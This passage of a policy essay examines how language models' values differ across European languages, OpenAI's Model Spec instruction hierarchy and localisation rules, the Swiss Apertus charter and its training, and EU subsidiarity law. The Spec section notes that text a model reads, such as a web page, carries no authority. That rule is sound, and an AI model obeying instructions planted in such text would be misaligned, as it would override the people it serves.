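| Work should always come first, even if it means less spare time | 0.39 |
| It is a duty to society to have children | 0.38 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.15 |
| When jobs are scarce, men have more right to a job than women | 0.12 |

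On having children, for example, the Llama model's most common answer was to disagree in six languages, agree in one and stay neutral in another. On same-sex parents, the seven models' most common answer was to agree in 55 of the 56 combinations of model and language, and to stay neutral in the other. In all 56, the models rejected giving men priority for jobs.

So the models varied least with language on two of the subjects that most divide European publics, sexual freedom and gender equality. Labat and colleagues suggest that this could come from training models to be harmless, since both statements are about treating a group of people worse than others. Answers on work and family duty might vary more because that training transfers incompletely between languages. They did not test either explanation, and all their models have open weights and are older than most of those in the ESS comparison.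 But if commercial models behave the same way, a teacher asking about two mothers will not get a different answer by writing in Czech or Portuguese.

Studies that give models political questionnaires disagree about how much language matters. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-item test that places people on an economic and a social axis. They then compared the models in pairs, for instance on which was further to the left. Four or five of the ten pairs changed order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, although some of these models were very close together to begin with. The general pattern held with new translations, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording and the questionnaire. *Multilingual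 Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also found significant differences between languages on the social axis for one small Llama model, including between English and each of Bulgarian, Romanian and Spanish.

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), by contrast, found negligible overall differences between languages, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues summarise it. Six models responded to 239 statements from voting advice tools in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Their answers did differ on a few issues, such as environmental protection, which received more support in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. When the researchers then trained models towards a political view using only English data, the answers shifted almost equally in all five languages.

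These studies may disagree about how much language matters because they asked different questions. The results in the table above suggest that language strongly affects answers to some questions and hardly affects answers to others. The experiment with English training data suggests that a provider's decisions in English can carry over to other large Western European languages, but it doesn't show whether they carry over as well to Bulgarian or Estonian.

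Changing the language of a prompt can change a model's answers without bringing them closer to those of the people who speak that language. In one set-up in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), a Llama model's answers were equally far from those of Czech respondents whether the prompt was in English or Czech, with a mean squared difference of 0.110. Switching from English to Czech brought the model's answers closer to those of British respondents, reducing the difference from 0.098 to 0.071.

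Models also tend to understate how much societies differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to predict how appropriate people in various societies would find everyday behaviour. When the researchers repeated the task in local languages for 16 societies, every model still predicted smaller differences than the survey had measured. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found almost the reverse problem with individuals. It gave two small models the demographic details of ESS respondents and had them answer as those people, but the answers reflected assumptions about the country rather than the person's attitudes.

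### Survey answers and real conversations

Few people ask a chatbot survey questions, and its answers to them may not predict what it writes when asked for a story, a letter or advice. The evidence on real use comes mostly from Anthropic, which can study its own users' conversations. *Values in the Wild* (2025) found that Claude mainly expresses values related to competent and supportive help. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in only 3.0% of conversations, typically when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

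Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, compared 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values each of its responses expressed, and the researchers condensed these labels into four scales, such as one from warmth to rigour. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. It was most cautious in English and most candid about its own errors in Dutch. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. Anthropic does not know what causes the differences or how much of the variation is desirable.

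The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after those controls, and that a Claude model assigned the labels. Anthropic tested the labelling for language bias but could not fully rule it out. The scales also describe Claude's manner more than its position on moral questions. A story can be warm or rigorous with or without two mothers in it. The studies of survey answers cover moral positions but not conduct, so neither they nor Anthropic's study of Claude's conduct shows how often two mothers appear in a story.

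### Scoring constitutional values in Germany

Another approach is to have models write about values and then score the text. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) at the Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, did this for the German public sector, where officials choosing a model may want to know whether it fits the country's constitution. They took eight values from the constitution: human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy, the rule of law, social justice, peace and environmental protection. They had 39 models write contributions to an imaginary political talk show about each value, in five scenarios that framed the value differently, such as positively or critically. Each model wrote ten texts for each combination of value and scenario.

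A text in favour of the value gets 2 points, a neutral text gets 1, and a text against it gets 0. If six of the ten texts are in favour and four are neutral, the total is 16 out of 20, so the score is 0.8. A text with arguments on both sides tends to be labelled neutral, so the score measures how one-sided the writing is. A model that defends freedom but discusses its limits will score lower than one that only praises it.

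Dalerci and colleagues labelled the texts in two ways, once with a large language model as judge and once with GottBERT, a smaller German model that they had trained on political parties' explanations of their positions. The results were often far apart:

| Model | Language model as judge | GottBERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.986 | 0.871 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.976 | 0.621 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.588 |
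| Apertus 8B | 0.960 | 0.904 |

Small models scored lower than medium-sized and large ones when a language model was the judge, but they scored highest on most of the values when GottBERT was used. Under both methods, no model's texts were negative about the constitution's values on average, and freedom drew some of the most mixed texts. Dalerci and colleagues leave open whether the favourable tone reflects real alignment or only a tendency to write positively.

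They also found that European models had the highest typical GottBERT scores on most values. They suggest that these models may have picked up European values in training, but say this needs more evidence. But the lowest GottBERT score of all 39 models, 0.536, belonged to a European model, Mistral Large 3. In the ESS comparison, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored about as low as GPT-5.5. A ministry that bought a European model to get European values would be relying on a weak indicator.

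## How do developers and states fit models to a country now?

A government that wants a chatbot to suit its country can adapt a global provider's model or build its own. Estonia is trying the first approach with OpenAI. Switzerland has taken the second with Apertus, an open model from its two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. OpenAI and the Swiss institutions both use the term "sovereign AI", but for different arrangements. OpenAI keeps control of the model it adapts for a country, whereas anyone can download and change Apertus and inspect its training data.

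OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues for adapting models to individual countries because only a few could build a frontier model themselves, and the rest want the best one available in a form that suits their languages, laws and "cultural norms and values". OpenAI's Model Spec determines how far a country can adapt the model.

### OpenAI's order of authority

The latest version of the Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it organises the guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Few Europeans would object to any of them, so the ranking of instructions matters more for localisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI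 Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this ranking essentially unchanged. It works as follows:

| Level | Who supplies the rules | What can change them | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation | Avoid violating applicable laws |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a message that users may not see | OpenAI's own system messages | Rules that vary with the user's age |
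| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model, with some defaults from OpenAI | An explicit developer instruction | Discuss only the school curriculum |
| User | The person in the conversation, with some defaults from OpenAI | An explicit instruction from the user or developer | Approach questions objectively |
| Guideline | OpenAI | An explicit instruction, or context alone | Avoid swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

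A later message overrides an earlier one at the same level. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. A higher-level instruction also overrides a lower one that defeats its evident purpose, even if their wording doesn't conflict. Text that the model reads, such as a web page, has no authority unless someone higher up has told the model to follow it.

Suppose an education ministry runs a chatbot for schools and has instructed it, at developer level, to depict only families with a mother and a father. If a teacher asks for a story about a child with two mothers, the chatbot won't write it, because the ministry's instructions take priority over hers. If the ministry has asked only for stories that suit six-year-olds, the chatbot will probably write the story. If the ministry has only published guidance about family stories on its website, the chatbot should treat that guidance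 as information, not as an instruction.

Some of the October changes affect what the model does when nobody gives an instruction. A new subsection covers how the model should use context, such as memories of earlier chats. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adjust to context without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. The model should therefore not assume that the teacher wants a traditional family just because the request is in Polish. It should also stay objective. It can argue for a perspective when someone explicitly asks, but it should not guess which perspective they would like to hear.

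OpenAI also added a default of following relevant social norms, which could have the opposite effect. Norms about how to present families to small children differ between countries and between schools in the same town. The model would have to identify whose norms are relevant before following them.

The ranking reflects OpenAI's view that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The new Spec adds a warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. On this view, when the question is whether Estonian children should hear about two mothers, a chatbot should check whether anyone with authority has given an instruction, and otherwise use its default, rather than work out an answer from moral philosophy.

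### What localisation may change

Under OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, localisation cannot override anything above guideline level, except to comply with the law. The Spec also contains the red lines, a short list of commitments about severe harm and human rights, and Mowshowitz reports that the red-line principles are unchanged in the new version. The February policy applies the localisation rule to objectivity. Localisation may affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. For instance, an Estonian version of ChatGPT could use local examples and a more formal manner, but it could not give a different account of the Soviet period from the one users get elsewhere.

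Many of the questions that divide Europeans are about neither facts nor tone. For example, a bedtime story with two mothers is as accurate as one with a mother and a father, but the two differ in more than tone. If no rule above guideline level covers the choice between them, OpenAI's policy allows localisation to change it. That may be sensible, since it lets versions differ where countries do, but it means the promise about facts does not protect a parent who objects to the local default, whichever default it is.

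OpenAI's main example of localisation is a pilot for students in Estonia, which adapts ChatGPT to local curricula and teaching methods. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's localisation rule applies to it. OpenAI commits to the rule only in direct-to-consumer products. It encourages administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles but does not require them to, because the principles "may not make sense in all cases". ChatGPT Edu appears to be such a subscription. If so, a school system could change more of the model's behaviour than localisation of the consumer version could. OpenAI points out that people can always use the consumer version instead, but this helps a seventeen-year-old student more than a six-year-old listening to a story the teacher has chosen.

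OpenAI's red lines apply to every deployment, including those it arranges with governments. One rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". A ministry that kept same-sex parents out of every story in a country's schools might be doing this, or it might only be choosing reading material. The wording could support either view, so OpenAI would have to decide.

OpenAI also sets rules by age. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. European parents and governments may disagree with the company's judgements about what suits a fifteen-year-old as much as they disagree about family stories.

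### When the law changes an answer

Because of the exception for legal compliance, a parliament can pass a law that changes ChatGPT's rules above guideline level, while a ministry that asks OpenAI to localise ChatGPT can get changes only at guideline level. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec also stresses more than the old one that the root rules are meant to prevent violations of applicable law. If a national law conflicted with EU law, a provider would still have to decide which one to apply.

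OpenAI promises to tell consumers when the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out. Each affected answer should state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. Answers should also identify anything the law requires ChatGPT to add. In the Spec, OpenAI commits more loosely to further transparency about other significant changes, such as those it makes through system messages, especially where fundamental rights are at stake.

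A notice explaining that the law prevents an answer is well suited to a deleted fact, but a changed default would be easy to overlook. For example, if a law barred chatbots from depicting same-sex couples to children, a teacher who asked ChatGPT for a story about two mothers should get such a notice. If the teacher asked only for a story about a family, ChatGPT would probably write about a mother and a father and give no notice, because nothing would seem to be missing.

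OpenAI chooses the values in this arrangement, and developers and users can adjust them within limits it sets. Estonia contributes its curricula and teaching methods to the pilot. OpenAI can revise the Spec whenever it likes and did so at least three times between December 2025 and October 2026, so the defaults in an Estonian classroom can change without a decision by anyone in Estonia. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance. But OpenAI's account of the localisation policy does not describe any survey of Estonians or any comparison of the pilot's answers with Estonian opinion.

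### Writing the Swiss AI Charter

The technical report *Apertus* (2025) argues that ready-made preference datasets generally do not account for the values of a particular population, and neither do reward models, which score answers by how good people are likely to find them. Apertus's developers therefore wrote their own principles for controversial topics.

These principles make up the Swiss AI Charter, which runs to just over two pages. The developers based it on what they describe as Switzerland's constitutional values: neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity. They also drew on the country's traditions of direct democracy, privacy protection and collective decision-making. The charter's 11 articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses, cover subjects including response quality, preventing harm, resolving value conflicts, collective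 decision-making and long-term sustainability. Under the article on human agency, for example, humans must always keep ultimate control, and responses should support people in making their own decisions.

Little in the charter's 11 articles is distinctively Swiss. Human agency is also one of OpenAI's five values, and any provider could adopt an article on respectful communication. None of the articles is specifically about family, religion or sexual morality. The developers wrote the charter for controversial topics, but it mostly describes how to discuss them.

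After drafting the charter, the developers surveyed 163 Swiss residents, whom they recruited through a laboratory at ETH and through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each respondent read all 11 articles in random order and rated how far chatbots should follow each one, from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". Leaving out neutral answers, 97.3% agreed on average. The lowest figure was 92.6%, for the article on educating people without giving licensed professional advice. If we count the neutral answers, average agreement was about 91%. (The developers say they used only the roughly 88% of respondents who passed an attention check. Some of the published shares are 0.5%, which is less than one person in a sample of 163, so the sample size or the percentages may contain an error.)

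This is more consultation than most developers report, but it is weak evidence that Apertus has Swiss values. The respondents could approve or reject finished articles, but they could not propose others or choose between rival versions. Abstract principles also tend to attract wide support, as the European surveys show, so people in Lisbon might have approved of the charter just as strongly. The sample was also small, with 163 people across 26 cantons, or about six per canton.

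### Training a model on the charter

The charter could influence Apertus in both of the usual training steps. In the first, the model imitates example answers, and only 226 of about 4.2 million examples followed the charter. Most of the charter's influence must therefore have come in the second step, where the model learns from scores, although *Value Drifts* found that this step usually changes a model's values less than the first.

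In the second step, the developers first had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, label each prompt as ordinary or ideologically controversial. A prompt counted as ordinary if it had one correct answer regardless of a person's ideology, and as controversial if ideology shaped the answer. The model's labels matched 73% of 800 labels from volunteers at ETH and EPFL. Any two volunteers agreed on only 66% of prompts. After adding prompts from two other collections to the controversial group, the developers had 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones.

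A request for a bedtime story doesn't fit either definition well. It has no single correct answer, but few people would call it ideological, and a classifier could easily put it with the ordinary prompts. In that case the charter would have little effect on how the model chooses the parents in the story.

Five Llama and Qwen models then answered the prompts. For ordinary prompts, each model wrote one answer without special instructions and one after being told to be truthful, helpful or honest. For controversial prompts, the developers instead gave the models various invented personas and one that reflected the charter. The personas should produce answers with more varied values. The developers also collected ten answers to each prompt from Apertus itself.

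A ready-made reward model, trained on 26 million pairs of better and worse answers, scored the answers to ordinary prompts. A language model with the charter in its instructions judged the answers to controversial prompts. The clause numbers let the judge cite the parts of the charter that supported its verdict.

Finally, the developers used the scores to train Apertus, with the same method for both kinds of prompt. It first converts each score into a rank. If *R* is the share of ten reference answers from Apertus that score no higher than a given answer, then an answer that equals or beats nine of them has *R* = 0.9. The method aims to multiply the probability of each answer by

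exp(R / β) / Z, where Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and Z keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The developers' settings gave an average β of about 0.03, after adjustment for answer length. At that value, an answer that equals or beats all ten should become about 33 times as likely as before. An answer with *R* = 0.9 should stay about as likely, and one with *R* = 0.5 should almost disappear. Real training only approximates this target, but it pushes the model strongly towards the answers the judge ranks highest.

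This training is very different from distributional pluralism. If the Swiss were evenly split on a question, the training would not aim to reproduce the split. But the judge might give its highest score to an answer that sets out both sides, because the charter favours consensus and openness about trade-offs. The result would then be closer to Overton pluralism.

This national model's training also depended heavily on foreign models. American and Chinese models generated many of the answers, and a Chinese model classified prompts as controversial or not. The charter gave the developers some control over what the judge rewarded, but only for about 16% of the prompts.

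### A federal country with one charter

A deployer can add the country's values again in the system prompt. LM Studio's copy of Apertus comes with a system prompt that contains the instruction "Emphasize consensus-building and federalist principles". The prompt also includes instructions to respect Switzerland's linguistic and cultural diversity and to support both local and international perspectives.

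Switzerland is outside the EU but resembles it in having several languages and in leaving wide powers, including over schools, to its cantons, as the EU does to its member states. Apertus's developers took account of the cantons mainly through language. They collected 46,923 training examples for Romansh, a national language with about 60,000 speakers, in six written varieties. They did not write separate charters for the cantons. An instruction to emphasise federalist principles may change what the model writes about who should decide a question, but it does not give Geneva and Appenzell different defaults.

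The survey asked residents about the charter, not about the trained model's answers, so it does not show whether the training worked. In *Apertus*, an article from USI, a university in southern Switzerland, the AI researcher Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli describes checks on whether the model's responses fit the principles of Swiss democracy. These checks depend on the judgement of whoever does them and cannot replace comparing the answers with Swiss opinion. The smaller Apertus model did well on both scoring methods in the German test of constitutional values, but that test covered Germany's values rather than Switzerland's.

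The developers chose the charter's contents themselves. They plan to let other institutions and communities revise it, in what they call a democratised process. Anyone who runs the model can already change its values, for example by deleting the Swiss system prompt or retraining the model on other principles. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, which announces a newer version from the same three institutions, invites public bodies and companies to inspect, adapt and improve that version. The charter therefore shapes the model's default values but cannot set minimum standards that every deployer must keep. OpenAI can enforce such standards because it controls its models, and a country that uses them has to accept those standards.

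### Other value documents

Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a different approach from either of these. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. On contested political questions, though, the two documents lead to similar behaviour. By default, the constitution has Claude give balanced information and generally avoid volunteering its own opinions. This default works when someone asks whether abortion is wrong. It is less useful for the bedtime story, because Claude has to choose which adults to put in it even if it keeps its opinion to itself.

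Anthropic can change its constitution. The document is meant for users everywhere, so there is no single national public to test it against. Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

The builders of a model for the whole EU could copy the Swiss method, using the Union's treaties or its Charter of Fundamental Rights instead of the Swiss constitution. They would probably find the same high approval. But they would learn more by showing people in each country several answers to the same controversial request and asking which one a chatbot should give. For the bedtime story, they could ask Estonians and Portuguese to choose between actual stories and check whether their choices differ.

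## How does EU law decide whether the Union or a member state should act?

Anyone building a model for the whole EU would have to decide which questions to settle for everyone and which to leave to each country. The Union faces the same problem whenever it makes a law. Its test, called subsidiarity, dates from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 and is now in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union. The test binds the EU's institutions, not companies, so no provider has to apply it to a value specification. But it offers an answer to when a higher level should leave a matter to a lower one, a question that Zeng and colleagues do not settle.

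### Five questions in order

Article 5 combines three principles. Conferral means that the Union has only the powers that the treaties give it. Subsidiarity determines whether the Union should use a power that it has, and proportionality limits how far it may go. Together they form a sequence:

| Question | If the answer is no |
| --- | --- |
| Have the treaties given the Union this power? | The Union cannot act |
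| Do the member states have power here too? | The Union alone can act, and the next two questions don't apply |
| Are the states unable to achieve the aim sufficiently? | The states keep the matter |
| Can the Union achieve it better, by reason of scale or effects? | The states keep the matter |
| Does the measure go no further than the aim requires? | The Union must narrow it |

The treaties list the areas in which the Union can act and how far its power extends in each. Only the Union can set customs tariffs, for example. It shares power with the states over the internal market, consumer protection, the environment, transport and several other areas, as the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* explains. In some areas, including education, it can only support, coordinate or supplement what the states do.

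When the Union and the member states share a power, states may make rules only to the extent that the Union has not. Granat points out in *Subsidiarity as a Principle of EU Governance* that once the Union has acted, states can no longer regulate the matter on their own. The Union does not have to act wherever it could, but the treaty has no rule for when it should hand a matter back to the states.

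The third and fourth questions are separate, and a proposal must pass both. If every state already inspects its playgrounds sufficiently well, the states keep that job even if the Union could do it slightly better. But if a factory in one country pollutes a river that flows through three others, the countries downstream cannot stop the pollution by changing their own laws. A common rule could, so the Union has a good case for acting.

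The last question applies to a measure's form as well as its content. A *directive* sets a goal and lets each member state write its own law to meet it, while a *regulation* applies directly in every member state. A regulation might therefore go too far if a directive would be enough.

### The yellow card

National parliaments can object to a proposal before it becomes law. Each country's parliament has two votes, one for each chamber if it has two chambers. After receiving a draft, a parliament or chamber has eight weeks to send a *reasoned opinion* explaining why it thinks the draft breaches subsidiarity. A parliament that only dislikes the values behind a proposal still has to argue that the proposal breaches subsidiarity.

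The 27 member states have 54 votes between them. A "yellow card" requires objections worth a third of the votes (18), or a quarter (14) if the draft concerns police cooperation or criminal justice. The institution that wrote the draft must then review it, but can keep it unchanged if it gives reasons. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, objections worth a majority of the votes (28) trigger an "orange card". If the European Commission, which proposes most EU laws, still keeps the proposal, Parliament and the Council of national ministers must consider the objection. Parliament can then reject the proposal by a majority of the votes cast, or the Council can reject it by 55% of its members.

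National parliaments have never triggered an orange card. They have triggered three yellow ones:

- In May 2012, 12 of the 40 parliaments and chambers objected to a regulation on strikes and other collective action by workers in the internal market. The Commission withdrew the proposal but denied that it had breached subsidiarity.
- In October 2013, 14 chambers from 11 countries objected to the creation of a European Public Prosecutor's Office. The Commission kept the proposal, and in 2017 a group of 20 member states went ahead without the rest.
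- In May 2016, 14 chambers from 11 countries objected to new rules on posted workers, whose employers send them temporarily to another member state. The Commission replied that posting workers crosses borders by definition. The rules became law in 2018.

Only one of the three proposals was dropped. The European Parliament's resolution of November 2025, *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity*, discusses why the procedure has had so little effect. It mentions the short deadline, the lack of transparency in EU law-making and national parliaments' limited knowledge of the process. Each parliament that doesn't take part also makes the threshold harder for the others to reach. The resolution calls for extending the deadline from eight weeks to twelve, and expresses concern at how little evidence there is that the Commission significantly changes its proposals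 in response to reasoned opinions.

The European Commission defends its record in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Principles of subsidiarity* (2026). It gives a joint reply once objections reach seven votes, well below the threshold for a yellow card. It also argues that Parliament and the Council may be able to act on objections more effectively than the Commission can by formally altering a proposal. Changing the procedure would require a new treaty.

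### What the Court of Justice checks

Once a measure is law, a member state can ask the Court of Justice to annul it for breaching subsidiarity, either on its own behalf or on behalf of its parliament. According to a working paper the European Parliament published in 2021, the Court had never annulled a measure on that ground. By November 2025, the early-warning procedure had led to two court cases, and the Court found no breach in either.

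One reason is that the Court's test is fairly easy to meet. In *Philip Morris* (2016), a case about EU tobacco rules, it held that it must check whether the legislator "was entitled to consider, on the basis of a detailed statement", that the Union could better achieve the aim. The legislator can meet this test even if its conclusion is wrong. In two earlier cases, the Court accepted that the Union had given sufficient reasons if the recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, made its compliance clear.

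The Court is also lenient on proportionality. In a case Estonia brought, it held that legislators do not breach the principle merely by failing to take account of one state's situation. In a Czech case, it held that they do not breach it by failing to carry out an impact assessment. The European Parliament objects to both rulings. The Estonian case matters most where publics disagree about values, because a country cannot defeat a common rule just by showing that its circumstances are unusual.

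Judges could be stricter, as Germany's experience shows. The German constitution has a similar test for when the federal government may legislate in areas it shares with the states (Länder). According to Granat, the original wording referred to uniform living conditions and was so loose that any law could easily satisfy it. In 1994 Germany tightened the test by requiring that a federal law be necessary, and the Federal Constitutional Court then ruled against several federal laws, including one on junior professors. Those rulings led to another amendment in 2006, which restricted the test to a list of subjects. So if a court enforces subsidiarity strictly, politicians may respond by narrowing the principle.

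More cases may reach the Court of Justice. In August 2024, 60 of the 577 members of the French National Assembly used a right under the French constitution to challenge an EU regulation on asylum. It was the first such action by a national parliament, and those 60 members were enough to bring it.

### Who chooses the aim?

Both subsidiarity questions are about how best to achieve an aim, and the Union's own legislators choose the aim. If they want to protect children from harmful chatbots, many states could do that reasonably well on their own. But if they want children to have the same protection in all 27 states, no state can achieve that alone, and the Union passes both parts of the test almost by definition. The test therefore favours the Union whenever legislators make uniformity part of the aim. Germany's original test had much the same weakness.

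Several demands in Parliament's 2025 resolution would help to meet this objection, though the resolution words it somewhat differently. Parliament wants the Commission to compare the member states and show that common rules are not "a disguised extension of competence". When it is unclear which level should act, Parliament wants the Commission to presume in favour of the lower one unless there is good evidence against it. The resolution also proposes discussing whether to create a separate "subsidiarity court". It passed by 337 votes to 245, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants national parliaments to be involved* reports that the majority came from the Christian Democrat, Conservative and far-right groups. Gheorghe Piperea, who followed the resolution for the conservative ECR Group, complained that the Commission had "legislated first and justified subsidiarity later".

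In *Addressing the Irregularities of Subsidiarity in the EU* (2026), Portella, a Catholic priest writing for the Danube Institute in Budapest, argues that the EU has used vague "European values" to claim power over marriage, education and other domestic matters. In his view, values are political commitments and cannot give the Union legal powers. His main example is a Hungarian law that bars minors from content depicting homosexuality, which might include a bedtime story with two mothers. He argues that the law is a purely national matter because it has no cross-border effects that would justify EU action.

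This example doesn't fit subsidiarity well. The principle limits how the Union uses its shared powers, but it does not release a state from EU law that already applies to it. Hungary could therefore lose a case about its own law without the Union having breached subsidiarity. Whether a national law violates the values in Article 2 of the treaty is a separate question. Portella's criticism that the Court defers to the EU's institutions is better supported, since even the European Parliament notes a "perceived reluctance" to enforce the principle.

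One reply to the objection about aims is that the Union cannot choose just any aim, because it can act only where the treaties give it power. No treaty gives it the power to make bedtime stories uniform, for instance. This reply works well where a power is narrow, but less well for the internal market, which covers almost anything that companies sell across borders.

Another reply is that the Commission has to justify the need for common rules. The Commission says its impact assessments examine whether a problem is widespread or limited to a few states, and whether it has the same cause throughout the EU. Significant or politically sensitive proposals that have an impact assessment also come with a standard form, or "grid", on subsidiarity. These checks can expose a weak case, but the Commission is assessing its own proposals. National ministers also vote on EU laws in the Council, so the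 states help to choose the aim, though this is less reassuring for a country whose minister is outvoted.

### The AI Act as a worked case

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the EU's main law on AI. Its subsidiarity argument is in recital 176, which is only two sentences long (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 176* page). According to the first sentence, the Act aims to improve the internal market and promote "human centric and trustworthy AI", while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. The member states cannot sufficiently achieve this aim, the sentence continues, and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. According to the second sentence, the Act goes no further than necessary.

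This mostly repeats the wording of Article 5. It also shows why the choice of aim matters, since a single state can hardly improve a market of 27 countries. But the case for common rules doesn't depend only on how legislators worded the aim. A provider may offer the same model in every member state, and meeting 27 sets of technical requirements could be slow and expensive. A fault in the model could also affect people in all 27 countries.

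The AI Act bans some practices, sets requirements for high-risk systems, and contains rules on transparency, general-purpose models and enforcement, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the first recital, in the text from the Council of the EU, the Act also prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation".

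The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, and states may keep or introduce laws that better protect workers when employers use AI. They also have a limited choice over *real-time remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people at a distance and without significant delay, for example by matching faces on a street camera against a database.

The Act bans police from using such systems in public places, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that member states can use three narrow exceptions. Police may use the systems to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in listed offences. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* specifies that these offences must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country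 concerned. The version on the website of Prighter, a compliance company, shows that each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority under national law, although police may start without it in urgent cases.

A state can allow all, some or none of these exceptions, and it can make its rules stricter. It cannot add other exceptions, such as one for shoplifting. The ban therefore sets a minimum level of restriction, and each country decides how much further to go.

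The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left the rules on biometric identification unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. These bans apply to a provider if the system is intended to produce such material, or if it foreseeably does so and lacks adequate safeguards.

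The amendments also moved some supervision from the states to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. With some exceptions, the Office now has exclusive authority over AI systems that run on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise other deployers. So the AI Office would normally supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT, while a national authority would supervise an education ministry that used OpenAI's model in a school chatbot.

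None of these rules prescribes a chatbot's views on moral questions. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, describes transparency duties for chatbots that address the risk of impersonation or deceit. A chatbot can meet such a duty by telling users it is a machine, whether or not it puts two mothers in a story. The Act's second recital, also reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU UK AI Navigator*, calls for applying the Act in accordance with the Union's values, but it does not list opinions for chatbots to hold.

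The Act does not address moral views, but that does not automatically leave them to the member states. If a national parliament passed a law on how chatbots may depict families to children, a provider could argue that the law restricts the use of AI without the Act's authorisation. The government could reply that the law protects children from certain content in any medium, a subject the Act does not cover. The first recital alone does not settle who would be right.

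### Effectiveness and self-determination

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that the philosopher Andreas Follesdal distinguishes two reasons to prefer a lower level. The first is effectiveness, meaning that the lowest level that can do a job effectively should do it. The second is self-determination, meaning that communities' governing themselves on matters that mainly affect them is valuable even if a higher authority would be more efficient.

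Effectiveness and self-determination often favour the same level of government. A town's residents know where their children play, and its playgrounds mainly affect them, so both reasons favour leaving playgrounds to the town. By contrast, few countries have the expertise to test whether a new AI model could help someone build a weapon, and an attack could harm people far beyond the country that missed the danger. Effectiveness therefore favours testing at a higher level, and self-determination gives little reason to object.

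They can also point to different levels of government. Suppose a team of historians in Brussels could write a better and cheaper school history book than any member state could. Effectiveness would favour the Brussels book. But Estonians could reasonably want to decide for themselves how their children learn about the Soviet period, even if their own book was a little worse. Improving the Brussels book would not answer their objection, which is about who decides.

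Article 5 is mostly about effectiveness. It gives self-determination some weight, because states keep the power to act if they can achieve an aim sufficiently, even if the Union would do it better. But if the states cannot achieve the aim sufficiently and the Union can, a country cannot keep the decision under this test just because its people would rather decide for themselves.

This would matter more if the higher level were better at almost everything. Rost considers a hypothetical superintelligent AI with authority over some public matters. Because the AI would be more effective, there would be constant pressure to give it authority over more matters, and self-determination would be the main reason to refuse.

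Self-determination does not necessarily favour the nation either. In the Catholic version of subsidiarity, which Pope Pius XI set out in 1931, the lower levels include families, schools and churches. Granat notes that the EU's version covers only public bodies, from the Union down to local government, and may have developed independently of the Catholic one. Portella wants the EU to recover the Catholic understanding, and hopes this would help countries such as Hungary to legislate according to Christian principles. But the Catholic version could also count against a national government, because a law that keeps a story from every child overrides parents who want their children to hear it. Article 5 does not help these parents, because it divides authority between the Union and its member states, not between a state and a family.

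## How do human rights judges decide how much countries may differ?

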